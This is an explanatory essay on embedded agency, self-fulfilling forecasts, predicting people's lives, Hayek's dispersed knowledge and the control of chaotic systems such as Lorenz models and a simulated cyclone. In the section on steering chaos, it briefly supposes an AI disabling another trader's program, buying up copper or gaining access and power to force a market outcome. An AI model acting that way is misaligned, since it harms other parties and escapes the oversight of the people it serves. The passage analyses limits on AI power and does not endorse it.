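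*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the difficulty of modelling a world that includes the modeller. Alexei is playing a video game from the outside. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it. To model everything in detail, she would have to include a model of herself that is as big as she is. Any real AI is in Emmy's position, although most theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei.

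The counting argument rules out only a device that could record any possible state. A world with a lot of repetition may still have a short description. A program can also contain a full copy of its own code without an endless series of copies inside copies. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2025) uses a theorem about such programs, by the logician Stephen Kleene, to argue that we might be living in a simulation that we ourselves are running.

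An agent can have a description of something without knowing what follows from it. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of ignorance *logical uncertainty*, and point out that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state but still be able to work out only roughly what follows. The same applies to an agent's knowledge of itself. A computer that needs an hour of calculation to reach a decision generally can't learn the result sooner by simulating itself, because the simulation has to do the same calculation.

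Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, 2025) study agents that exist as patterns inside a larger computation. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white squares that change according to the colours of their neighbours. The grid around an agent always has more capacity than the agent does. They reward agents for behaviour that keeps getting more complex but stays predictable from past experience, and show that an agent does worse under this measure if it ever stops learning. The measure is unusual, but the advice to keep learning is sensible for any system that can't store the whole truth.

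Many guarantees for learners assume that the true description of the world is one of the possibilities the learner considers. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without this assumption, an agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may be poorly calibrated, and its search for causes may fail.

Suppose a learner believes a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Ten more heads than tails make the learner 98% sure of the wrong answer. After 1,000 tosses, a typical gap between heads and tails is about 32, which gives odds of more than 400,000 to 1. The gap keeps changing and eventually reverses, making the learner just as sure of the other wrong answer.

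An agent that can predict its own choices may find it harder to choose. To compare a five-dollar bill with a ten-dollar bill, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one. A common method is to calculate the probability of a result given the action. If the agent is already certain that it won't take the ten, the probability of any result given that it does is 0/0, which is undefined.

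Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent for which this goes badly wrong. It looks for logical proofs about its options, and with enough time it proves that taking the ten would yield nothing, so it takes the five. The statement is true only because the agent never takes the ten, and in logic anything follows from a false assumption. This problem did not arise in the previous discussion of causes because an intervention sets a variable from outside, but Emmy cannot set her own choice from outside.

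### Self-models that randomise or leave things out

One remedy is to answer at random when any fixed answer would be wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player will lose to an opponent who notices the pattern, but choosing each move at random with equal probability leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

*Reflective oracles*, which researchers introduced in 2015, apply this idea to self-prediction. An oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions that no ordinary program can always answer, such as what another program will do. Suppose the lamp's controller asks the oracle whether the lamp has more than a 50% chance of coming on, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time at random, the lamp's chance of coming on is exactly 50%, and at that point the rules permit either answer. This removes the contradiction, but all anyone can learn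 about the lamp is that it has an even chance of being on.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work to describe agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. If an agent's list of possible universes includes the true one, with the agent in it, its predictions converge to the truth even when the other agents keep learning. For agents that predict each other, Meulemans and colleagues replace the endless chain of "I predict that you predict that I predict" with one set of predictions that is consistent with every agent using it.

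Such an agent can also use its own reasoning to predict what others will do. Suppose two copies of one AI must separately decide whether to cooperate, and each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Under standard game theory, both should betray. An agent that sees itself as part of the world may instead cooperate, because it expects its copy to make the same choice. Both then end up better off than if both had betrayed. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is rational, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

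No computer can run the ideal version, which, like Solomonoff induction, considers every computable possibility, but a computer can approximate parts of it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives strategies for players who don't know what game they are in. Over time, the probability that a player's strategy is close to the best response to the others approaches 1. These strategies are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, though in general nobody can tell when it has settled. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes reflective oracles as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach because one can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess.

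Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. The network always produces a prediction without getting caught in a loop. If the prediction is poor, the network can reason explicitly through a few rounds of "you expect me to expect", which adds computation but no new information. The analogy is plausible, but the theorems don't guarantee that a real network will find consistent predictions.

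The other remedy is to leave most of the machine out of its own model. A delivery robot doesn't have to simulate its circuits if its model includes the facts that it delivers about 20 parcels an hour and needs charging after six hours. If its jobs usually take 30% longer than planned, it can add 30% to the next estimate. These figures will be wrong if a worn bearing halves its speed. Demski and Garrabrant regard such high-level models as unavoidable for an agent smaller than its world, but nobody has a good general theory of when to switch to a more detailed model or what to do when the two give different answers.

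### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank thinks an applicant may not repay a loan, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

Traffic forecasts usually work the other way. Suppose two roads lead into a town, and an app forecasts the share of drivers, f, who will take the northern one. Drivers avoid a road that they expect to be busy, so the true share is 0.8 − 0.6f. If the app forecasts 80%, only 32% take the northern road. A self-consistent forecast has to satisfy

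f = 0.8 − 0.6f, so 1.6f = 0.8 and f = 0.5

If the app forecasts 50%, then 50% of drivers take the road. No other forecast comes true.

The app could find this number without knowing the formula by using each day's true share as the next day's forecast. If it started at 80%, its next forecasts would be 32%, 61%, 44%, 54% and 48%, and the distance from 50% would shrink by 40% a day. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, so that the true share was 1.1 − 1.2f, the self-consistent forecast would still be 50%, but the app's forecasts would move away from it. Starting at 60%, the next ones would be 38%, 64%, 33% and 71%.

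Developers face the same problem when they regularly retrain a model on new data that the model has influenced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the outcomes aren't too sensitive to changes in the model and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge.

**A self-consistent forecast may not produce the best outcome.** Suppose the southern road always takes 30 minutes, and the northern one takes 10 minutes plus 0.4 minutes for each percentage point of drivers on it. With half the drivers on each road, both take 30 minutes, so nobody would gain by switching. But if only 25% took the northern road, they would need 20 minutes, the rest would still need 30, and the average would fall to 27.5. To get this split by forecast alone, the app would have to falsely announce that about 92% of drivers would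 take the northern road, and drivers would presumably soon stop believing it. A toll on the northern road could produce the same split without a false forecast.

A self-consistent forecast may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The self-consistent forecast is then 75%, with an expected Brier score of 0.1875. A forecast of 83% makes the true chance 77%, so it is miscalibrated, but its expected score is slightly better at 0.183 because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

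**Whether a self-consistent forecast always exists.** In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people's reactions can falsify them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered him with a geometric argument. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, both between 0 and 1, a curve with no jumps must somewhere meet the line on which the two are equal, and the forecast at that point is correct. This argument doesn't apply to the lamp, because its curve jumps. If the lamp comes on for any forecast below 50% and goes off for any other, no single forecast is correct.

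*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can handle even jumps by randomising, and can learn to do so efficiently from data. For the lamp, it can forecast 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The lamp comes on after every 49% and goes off after every 51%, so it is on half the time, which matches the average forecast of 50%. The forecasts will look perfectly calibrated on any test too coarse to distinguish 49% from 51%, although nobody could use them to tell whether the lamp will be on.

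Perdomo proves that a forecast can pass all the usual tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose a bank's depositors believe whatever probability of failure they hear, and their withdrawals make it true. Every forecast is then self-consistent, including 50%, the least informative one. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are both perfectly accurate, but the first saves the bank and the second destroys it. A forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy, so somebody has to decide what the forecast is for.

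### Predicting individual lives

Predictions about people also fail for reasons other than self-reference, since many never reach the people they describe. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested how much researchers could learn from a large set of records. It used a study that had followed American children from birth, with almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families. Researchers received data up to age nine and some of the results at age 15, and had to predict the rest. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 160 teams submitted predictions for six outcomes. Some based their models on theory, while others started with as many variables as possible.

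The organisers scored the teams by R², which is 0 for a forecast no better than guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best scores were only about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

These scores are hard to compare, because some outcomes are much rarer than others. In the training data, 21% of families had experienced a layoff but only 6% an eviction. Predicting a 6% chance of eviction for every family gives a Brier score of 0.056, which already looks excellent. An R² of 0.05 would improve it only to 0.054.

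In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out what the records had missed. They conclude that people should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some of the relevant events happen only after the data end. For example, no amount of computing can extract a grandparent's illness from records that end six years earlier, when the child is nine.

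Richer data can still help. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a model that treats a person's life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text. They trained it on Danish registers of jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses, then used it to predict which adults would die within four years. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.41 with the actual outcomes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was roughly 11% better than the next best method, a real improvement but still far from reliably identifying who will die.

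Written text seems to contain information that ordinary survey variables lack. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays that British people born in 1958 wrote as children. The essays predicted the writers' education and cognitive ability about as well as, or better than, genetic data or experts' assessments. But the study covers a single generation, and it can't show which qualities of the essays matter or why.

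**Simulated survey respondents.** In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a long survey as each of them would. It matched about 69% of their answers. When the people repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the simulations were about 85% as accurate as the people were at reproducing their own answers. Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics scored 71% on this relative measure.

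A larger 2025 comparison by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues was less encouraging. They built a "digital twin" of each participant from many earlier answers, then tested the twins in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the participant's was only about 0.2. The two results are compatible because a general survey mostly asks about stable attitudes, and a two-hour interview would cover many of those. The new studies put people in situations they hadn't discussed. Both results predate today's strongest models, and better models may close some of the gap, but neither study tested whether a simulation could predict what someone will do years later, as the Fragile Families Challenge did.

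### Knowledge that no single mind holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the greatest obstacle to ordering a society from one place was that no single mind has all the knowledge required. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he grants that if someone had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of a country's resources would be a mathematical problem. But he argues that these facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people.

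Much of this knowledge concerns a particular time and place. Hayek gives the example of a shipper who makes a living by knowing which ships are about to sail half empty. In his view, prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less tin, although hardly any of them know about the mine. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. An experienced baker can feel when dough is ready but may be unable to write a rule for it.

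Hayek was taking part in a long debate about central planning. In 1920, Ludwig von Mises had argued that planners without market prices couldn't calculate what anything was worth. The socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that they could set prices by trial and error, raising them where goods ran short. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

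Tills, phones and satellites now record much of what Hayek thought only local people could know, such as which ships are half-empty. Huge companies such as Amazon plan the movement of goods on a larger scale than some national economies once did. In *The Human Governance Problem*, Atreides (2023) quotes Hayek's remark about a single mind but treats it as a limit of human minds in particular. He notes that the US tariff schedule is 4,334 pages long and that nobody can take all of it into account. He argues that an AGI whose capacity could grow with the problem could manage systems that are now too complex for anyone.

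His example of the Colorado River supports part of this. Since 1922, American states have allocated 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, which is more than usually flows through it. Better measurement and arithmetic could have prevented that mistake. But to decide who should get less water, a planner needs to know how much each farmer would lose, which a sensor in the river can't measure.

Hayek's defenders reply that people reveal some of this knowledge only by choosing. Suppose an airline has sold one seat too many, and three passengers would accept a flight the next day for £100, £250 and £600. The airline may know their ages, addresses and past journeys, but not these prices, and the passengers may not have thought about them until now. If the airline asks how much they want and pays the lowest bidder that amount, all three have a reason to exaggerate. If it instead pays the lowest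 bidder the second-lowest bid, all three do best by naming their true prices, and the airline pays £250. The airline can therefore gather the knowledge, but it does so by running a small market.

A planner could try to predict the bids instead. The work on simulated respondents suggests that its predictions would often be roughly right, which may be enough for stocking supermarkets. They would be least reliable for a passenger whose sister is getting married in the morning, or for a product that nobody has yet been able to buy.

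People would also respond to the predictions. If a planner gave more water to farms that looked needy, farmers would have a reason to make their farms look needy, and the data would become less reliable. Perdomo and colleagues treat this kind of gaming as a special case of performative prediction, so a planner might retrain the model until retraining no longer changed it. But the farmers could also use computers to predict the planner. Each improvement in AI would then make the planner's model more powerful and the people it has to predict more complicated.

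## Intervening to create order

Knowledge creates order only when someone acts on it, so the result depends on what a controller can do as well as what it knows. For example, a planner who correctly predicts how every farmer will respond still needs a way to move water.

In 1956, Ross Ashby, co-author of the good regulator theorem, formulated the *law of requisite variety*, under which a controller that faces many different disturbances needs many different responses to keep the outcome steady. If different disturbances always produce different outcomes under the same response, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

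Suppose boxes reach a warehouse robot facing north, east, south or west, and the robot should send them all on facing north. If it can only leave a box alone or turn it halfway round, it can correct the boxes facing south but not those facing east or west. With four disturbances (the starting directions) and two responses, there will be at least two outcomes, even if the robot knows which way each box is facing. If it could also make quarter turns in both directions, it would have four responses and could line up every box.

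### What an observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller gains by looking before it acts. They proved that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where ΔH_closed is the fall in a system's entropy when the controller observes it, and ΔH_open is the largest fall the controller could achieve blind. I(X;C) is the number of bits of information about the system's state, X, that the controller's choice of action, C, reflects. Each bit of observation can therefore lower the entropy by at most one bit more than acting blind could.

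If a parcel is equally likely to be in any of a carousel's eight slots, its position has 3 bits of entropy. A controller that can only rotate the carousel can't reduce that entropy without information about where the parcel is, because after any rotation the parcel is still equally likely to be in any slot. If a sensor reports whether the parcel is in slots 1–4 or slots 5–8, the controller can rotate the carousel half a turn in the second case and leave it alone in the first. The parcel then always ends up in slots 1–4, and the entropy falls to 2 bits. The controller can't reduce it further with that one reading, because four slots are still possible and a rotation moves those four possibilities to four new places without merging any of them. A second yes-or-no reading would bring the entropy down to 1 bit, and a third to zero.

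If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, its reading is worth only 0.53 bits, and the entropy falls to 2.47.

Information helps only if it affects the action. Suppose the controller knows the parcel's exact slot but can only choose between half a turn and no turn. A choice between two actions can reflect at most one bit, so the entropy still can't fall below 2 bits, as Ashby's law also predicts. A system with a complete model of a building but control of only one heater switch can use at most one bit of that knowledge each time it sets the switch.

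Some actions create order without information about the current state. If the carousel could tip every slot into the same bin, the entropy would fall from 3 bits to zero without a sensor. Similarly, a heater stuck on makes a room reliably hot. Observation is most valuable when the available actions can't merge different states into one.

In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define the blind term as the most uncertainty that any action could remove from any starting situation. The definition covers every starting situation because information can put the controller in one where the same action removes more. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of four bins, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. One lever sends whatever is in bins 1 and 2 to the exit, and another does the same for bins 3 and 4. Pulling either lever blind leaves a 50%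 chance that the parcel is at the exit and a 25% chance for each of the other two bins, or 1.5 bits, so it removes only 0.5. But a controller that knows which pair of bins holds the parcel can always send it to the exit, which removes all 2 bits. Learning the pair supplies 1 bit, and pulling the right lever then removes the other, because the parcel is equally likely to be in either bin of the pair.

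The bound covers one observation followed by one action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the many-step version very weak. That version leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the current action, so a controller with memory may exceed it. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a counterpart for repeated actions, which concerns the entropy of physical systems.

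### Paying for order elsewhere

After the carousel has turned, the controller's memory still holds a record of which half the parcel was in. It has to clear that record before it can reuse the space. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

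1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

The carousel has lost a bit of entropy, and the surroundings have gained at least as much. Touchette and Lloyd point out that when a controller acts without observing the system, any entropy it removes must likewise reappear in the controller or its environment. A refrigerator makes its contents cold and uniform by warming the kitchen.

Landauer's minimum is far too small to be a practical obstacle. For the 226 bits in a shuffled pack of cards, it comes to about 6.5 × 10^−19 joules. Lifting one card by a centimetre takes more than 200 trillion times as much energy. In practice, most of the cost of creating order comes from instruments, machinery and labour.

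### How chaos helps a controller

Chaos makes control harder because the controller keeps losing information about the system. Under the number-doubling rule, the uncertainty about a number doubles at every step, so the controller loses one bit per step. To keep the number within a window 0.01 wide, the controller has to measure it at each step to within a window 0.005 wide, because the uncertainty will double by the next step.

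But chaos also amplifies whatever the controller does. A push of 0.0001 shifts the number by about 0.1 ten steps later. A controller that pushes in the right direction early enough can therefore have a large effect with very little force.

In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Ott, Grebogi and Yorke turned this into a method. A chaotic system doesn't settle into a repeating cycle on its own, but it has many cycles that it would follow forever if nothing disturbed it. These cycles are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point. The system passes close to each of them sooner or later, so the controller waits until it nears the chosen cycle, then makes small changes to one adjustable setting to keep it there. According to course notes from Caltech, one can select a cycle of a different length just by changing these small corrections.

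Touchette and Lloyd simulated the method on the rule that x becomes r × x × (1 − x), with r set to 3.7825. A value of 0.7356 would repeat forever, but any small deviation from it grows by about 78% per step, with x landing alternately above and below 0.7356. The controller adds 7 × (x − 0.7356) to r, but only when x is between 0.725 and 0.745.

Suppose x is 0.7406, which is 0.005 too high. Without control, the next value would be 0.7266, or 0.009 too low. The controller raises r by 7 × 0.005 = 0.035, so the next value is 0.7333, only 0.0023 too low. The error more than halves at each step, and the controller never has to change r by more than about 2%. In the simulation, the controller was active from step 50 to step 150, and the chaos returned as soon as it stopped.

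Touchette and Lloyd also checked their bound on about 10,000 simulated paths. For this target, the bound implies that the controller can't hold x within a window narrower than about 1.5 times the precision of its sensor. The method came close to this limit with a sensor that rounded its readings to a grid, but did noticeably worse with one that added random noise.

Ott and colleagues' method can work from a record of measurements, without the system's equations. Later in 1990, other physicists used the method to switch a real system between two cycles at will. The main practical problems are that the system may take a long time to approach the chosen cycle and that noise may knock it away again. The method also suits systems with only a few important variables much better than it suits the atmosphere.

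### Steering a system without seeing its true state

A simulated controller can easily look better than it is, because the researchers know the exact state of the system and may let the controller use it. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) avoided this by using one simulation to stand in for nature and giving the controller only noisy measurements of it.

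For nature they used Edward Lorenz's 1963 model, which has three variables. Its path looks like the two wings of a butterfly: it circles in one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at irregular times. The controller's task was to keep it in one wing. It worked like this:

1. Every eight time steps, the controller takes a measurement and combines it with its previous forecast, as weather centres do in data assimilation.
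2. It runs three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the present, each covering about 300 steps, or four circuits of a wing.
3. If all three stay in the wing, it does nothing.
4. If any of them crosses over, the controller compares it with a forecast that stays. It uses the difference between the two to choose the direction of a small push, which it repeats at each step until the next measurement.

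With pushes of 0.04 per step, less than 3% of the typical measurement error, nature stayed in its wing for all 8,000 steps in 37 of 40 trials. Similar pushes in random directions did not work. Forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits rarely gave enough warning.

A push could be too small or too large. Only 2 of the 40 trials succeeded with a push of 0.02, and only 21 with a push of 0.5. Small pushes did no harm when the forecast crossing was a false alarm, but large ones could cause problems themselves.

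More surprisingly, the controller did at least as well when it could measure only one of the three variables. Its estimates of nature's state were almost three times less accurate, yet it succeeded in all 40 trials with pushes of 0.04 and in 36 with pushes of 0.5. The likely reason is that a less certain controller produces more varied forecasts, so at least one is more likely to reveal a danger. Sawada (2024), in *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems*, suggests something similar, since he had to widen the spread of the forecasts artificially to make Miyoshi and Sun's method work.

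Sawada's own method adapts data assimilation by replacing the new measurement with a goal for the future. The same calculation then finds a small change to the present that would bring the goal about. On the butterfly model, this kept the system in the chosen wing throughout 16,000 cycles of measurement and correction. Looking further ahead allowed smaller pushes, because they had longer to grow. But it also carried a risk, and with one 300-step setting the system left its normal range of behaviour.

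These models are tiny. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used small, pre-designed pushes to avoid extreme events in a somewhat larger simplified model of the atmosphere. But a weather model has hundreds of millions of variables, and nobody can adjust most of them in the real atmosphere.

### A simulated tropical cyclone

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried the method on a realistic storm simulation. The simulated region was 2,000 km across, with grid points 5 km apart and 50 vertical levels. One simulation stood in for nature, and the controller had an ensemble of 100 others. Each hour for 72 hours, the controller took in new observations, forecast the next hour and chose where to intervene.

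Sawada and colleagues aimed to weaken the storm by raising the pressure at its centre from about 955 hectopascals to 960. Their controller could only remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air, within 500 km of the centre. They also varied a threshold, λ, that limited the controller to places where its predicted effect was clearest. It could act almost everywhere near the storm at λ = 0, but at only one point at λ = 1.

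The storm weakened in five of the six experiments. The controller mostly removed vapour about 250 km from the centre, near the most active thunderstorms, and changed locations as the storm changed. This suppressed the thunderstorms around the eye, so they released less heat and the winds dropped. Nobody had programmed the controller with an account of how cyclones work. The sixth experiment, with λ = 0.95, confined the controller to the fewest places and had no lasting effect on the storm.

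In the successful experiments with high thresholds, the area treated at any one time could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres. An earlier study of cooling the sea surface had concluded that weakening a cyclone would require treating about 100,000 square kilometres, and judged this infeasible. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because the area it treated moved. If the controller treated a different 1,000 square kilometres in each of the 72 hours, the total would be 72,000 square kilometres.

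The interventions were also large in absolute terms. The controller removed about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, or roughly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues compare this removal with cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. Some surface films can cut evaporation by up to 50% in ideal conditions, but their performance on a stormy ocean and their effects on marine life are unknown. A fleet would also have to reach a new position every hour near a cyclone.

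The simulation made the controller's task easier in other ways too. The controller made its forecasts with the same weather model that stood in for the real atmosphere, so its rules contained no errors. It also received measurements of wind, temperature and humidity at every second grid point, far more than real instruments provide. Sawada and colleagues tested a single idealised storm and left estimating the success rate to later work. They state that their results do not confirm that weakening real cyclones is feasible.

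People have tried to weaken real storms. In September 1961, an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Tropical Cyclone Esther, and another aircraft then measured weaker winds there. This led to Project STORMFURY, which began in 1962 and ran for about two decades but never established that seeding reliably weakens storms. Cyclones often weaken or strengthen by themselves, and nobody can re-run a real one without the silver iodide to see whether seeding made the difference. Sawada and colleagues could make this comparison because they simulated the same storm with and without intervention.

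### Could a superintelligence steer chaotic systems?

The argument that chaos limits any intelligence is about prediction. Some critics reply that chaotic systems should be the easiest to steer. If small causes have large effects, an AI that knows a system's rules and present state could guide it with a very weak influence. One critic claims that, however weak the AI's influence, some finite level of precision would let it control the system arbitrarily far into the future.

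The experiments support part of this. Miyoshi and Sun's controller could forecast only a few circuits ahead, but it kept the system in the chosen wing for more than a hundred because it kept making new short forecasts. If weather errors double every two days, an observer who checks every 12 hours has to correct for only 19% growth between checks, while one who acts once and then waits 20 days has to allow for growth by a factor of about a thousand.

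The same comparison shows that to steer a chaotic system, a controller must keep observing it and remain able to act on it. The chaos returns as soon as control stops, as the simulation of Ott and colleagues' method showed. An AI could not make a single change to the atmosphere today to arrange the weather two months from now. Errors grow much faster in storm clouds than in large weather systems, so the AI would need to observe storm clouds far more often and in far more detail.

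A push must also be strong enough to offset the new disturbances that real systems constantly receive, or it achieves nothing. In an undisturbed system, any push may be enough if the controller measures precisely enough. Even in the butterfly model, where the only noise was in the measurements, halving the push from 0.04 to 0.02 turned almost certain success into almost certain failure.

Other agents may also counteract what the AI does. Suppose an AI wants to move the price of copper to 110 and another trader's program sells whenever the price is above 100. The program needs only a price feed and enough copper, not a forecast or a model of the AI. The trader could also make some decisions by tossing a coin. Each toss adds at most one bit of entropy, which the AI can't remove in advance and has to observe and offset afterwards. If the trader reacts faster than the AI can, a more accurate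 world model may make little difference.

This defence has limits, because an AI might disable the other trader's program, buy up the copper or set up a system that keeps correcting the price. Those options depend on money, access and power more than on chaos. Steering therefore lets an AI get around the limits on long-range forecasting only where it has continuous access and nobody effectively resists, and under those conditions it might not need chaos to achieve its goal.

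### Making order without a full model

Most of the order that people maintain comes from methods that need only a small part of a world model. The simplest is *feedback control*, repeatedly observing a system and correcting it. A thermostat needs to measure only a room's temperature, which reflects the effects of an open window, a cold front or a broken boiler. Hayek's account of prices describes something similar for a whole economy, without a central controller.

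Even a good correction needs very little knowledge. If a controller corrects the full deviation from the target that a thermometer shows, it passes the thermometer's error on to the room. Touchette and Lloyd show that the best fraction to correct depends only on how far the room typically is from its target and how far the thermometer is typically wrong. The controller can calculate this fraction, which is the same as the gain in the Kalman filter, without a model of the building.

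Feedback can work even when a system's rules change. In *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control*, Ravishankar, Restrepo and Skardal (2026) applied known pushes to a simulated system and trained a small neural network to infer the pushes from the system's behaviour. When they later changed one of the system's parameters, the network treated the change as an unknown push, and the controller cancelled most of it. One system that would have become chaotic stayed close to its original repeating cycle, although the controller never had the system's equations.

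The method needs a period in which someone can safely push the system and watch it respond, and in these simulations the controller could act on every variable. That is realistic for an electronic circuit but not for a national economy.

A controller may need to act only when there is danger. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025) describes controllers for a toy atmosphere with seasons and random noise. One acts when small errors are about to grow quickly. Another sorts the weather into a few broad patterns, estimates the chance of moving into a dangerous one and acts when that chance is too high. The two kinds of warning tended to coincide, which suggests a coarse summary of the weather can be enough to decide when to intervene.

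**Barriers and safe regions.** A sea wall protects a town from any surge lower than the wall, including surges that nobody forecast. Many different states of the sea leave the town in the same state, so the wall works without information about the sea, like the carousel that tips every slot into the same bin.

A barrier can also be a rule about where to keep a system. *Partial control of chaos* (Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán, 2018) reviews a method that lets a system stay chaotic but keeps it out of a harmful state, such as the extinction of a species in an ecological model. The algorithm starts with the whole acceptable region. It removes every point from which a disturbance could carry the system too far for the controller to bring it back, then repeats this on what is left. If any points remain, they form a *safe set*, and the controller can return the system to this set after every step,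 indefinitely.

A controller can keep a system within bounds even when its corrections are smaller than the disturbances. For example, take a number that triples at each step if it is below 1/2 and becomes three times its distance from 1 if it is above 1/2. If it ever exceeds 1, it turns negative at the next step and then keeps falling without limit. The values 1/6 and 5/6 are safe because both lead to 1/2 at the next step. A disturbance of up to 0.4 can then move the number anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. Since 1/2 is midway between the two safe values, a disturbance in either direction leaves the number closer to one of them, and never more than 1/3 away. Corrections of at most 1/3 are therefore enough to withstand disturbances of up to 0.4.

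For a standard chaotic system called the Hénon map, Capeáns and colleagues found that corrections of 0.18 could withstand disturbances of 0.3. With weaker corrections, there was no safe set. Calculating the set requires knowing the system's rule and the largest possible disturbance, but the controller doesn't have to forecast the system's long-term path.

Often the best option is to change the system so that it is no longer chaotic and needs no controller. Bolting the two rods of a double pendulum together turns it into an ordinary pendulum. In the rule that replaces x with rx(1 − x) at each step, setting r to 2.8 makes small deviations shrink by about 20% per step, so x settles to a steady value without anyone measuring it. Similarly, a good pinball player catches the ball on a raised flipper, where its next move is easy to control, instead of trying to predict its path through the bumpers.

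Models are still useful alongside these methods, because feedback works poorly when corrections take time to arrive. Suppose a shower is 4°C too cold, and each turn of the tap corrects the whole error but takes effect one step late. The water will be 4°C too cold for two steps, exactly right for one, 4°C too hot for two and exactly right for one, and this cycle will repeat forever. Someone who corrects only a quarter of the error each time will reach the right temperature slowly. Someone who knows about the delay can turn the tap once and wait.

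A model matters even more when a single error could be catastrophic. A thermostat can let a room get a little too cold before it responds, but an operator can't learn to run a nuclear reactor by letting it melt down. For such systems, people need a model that is accurate about dangerous states before anyone has seen them, but they learn least from ordinary experience about the rare transitions into those states.

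## Whether accurate understanding leads to good action

People chose the targets for all the controllers in the previous section. The last step of the claim about AGI is that a system with an accurate enough view of the world would choose good targets itself.

### One river, two plans

Suppose a storm will bring 10 million cubic metres of water a day into a reservoir for three days. The reservoir has room for 10 million more, and the town below the dam floods if more than 8 million a day flow past it. A planner with an accurate model can work out that releasing 7 million a day from the start will protect the town, because the reservoir gains only 9 million in total. The planner could use the same model to flood the town by keeping the gates shut, and nothing in the model makes one plan better than the other. With the gates shut, the reservoir would be full after one day, and 10 million a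 day would pour over the dam for the next two.

An operator who underestimates the storm might keep the gates shut to save water for the summer and accidentally flood the town. Good intentions therefore aren't enough without accurate knowledge, but it's less clear that such knowledge produces good intentions.

Richens and colleagues describe how world models, goals and behaviour are related. Planning uses a world model and a goal to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer the goal. Their theorem shows that the world model can be recovered from a policy and its goals. None of these methods derives a goal from a world model alone. The agents in the theorem are given their goals from outside, and an agent that is competent at every goal of a given depth can flood the town as competently as it can save it.

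People can also disagree about what counts as order in a river. A barge company wants the same depth all year, while farmers on the flood plain want the river to cover their fields with silt every spring. Both patterns are predictable and have low entropy, but a planner who can produce either one still has to decide whose wishes count.
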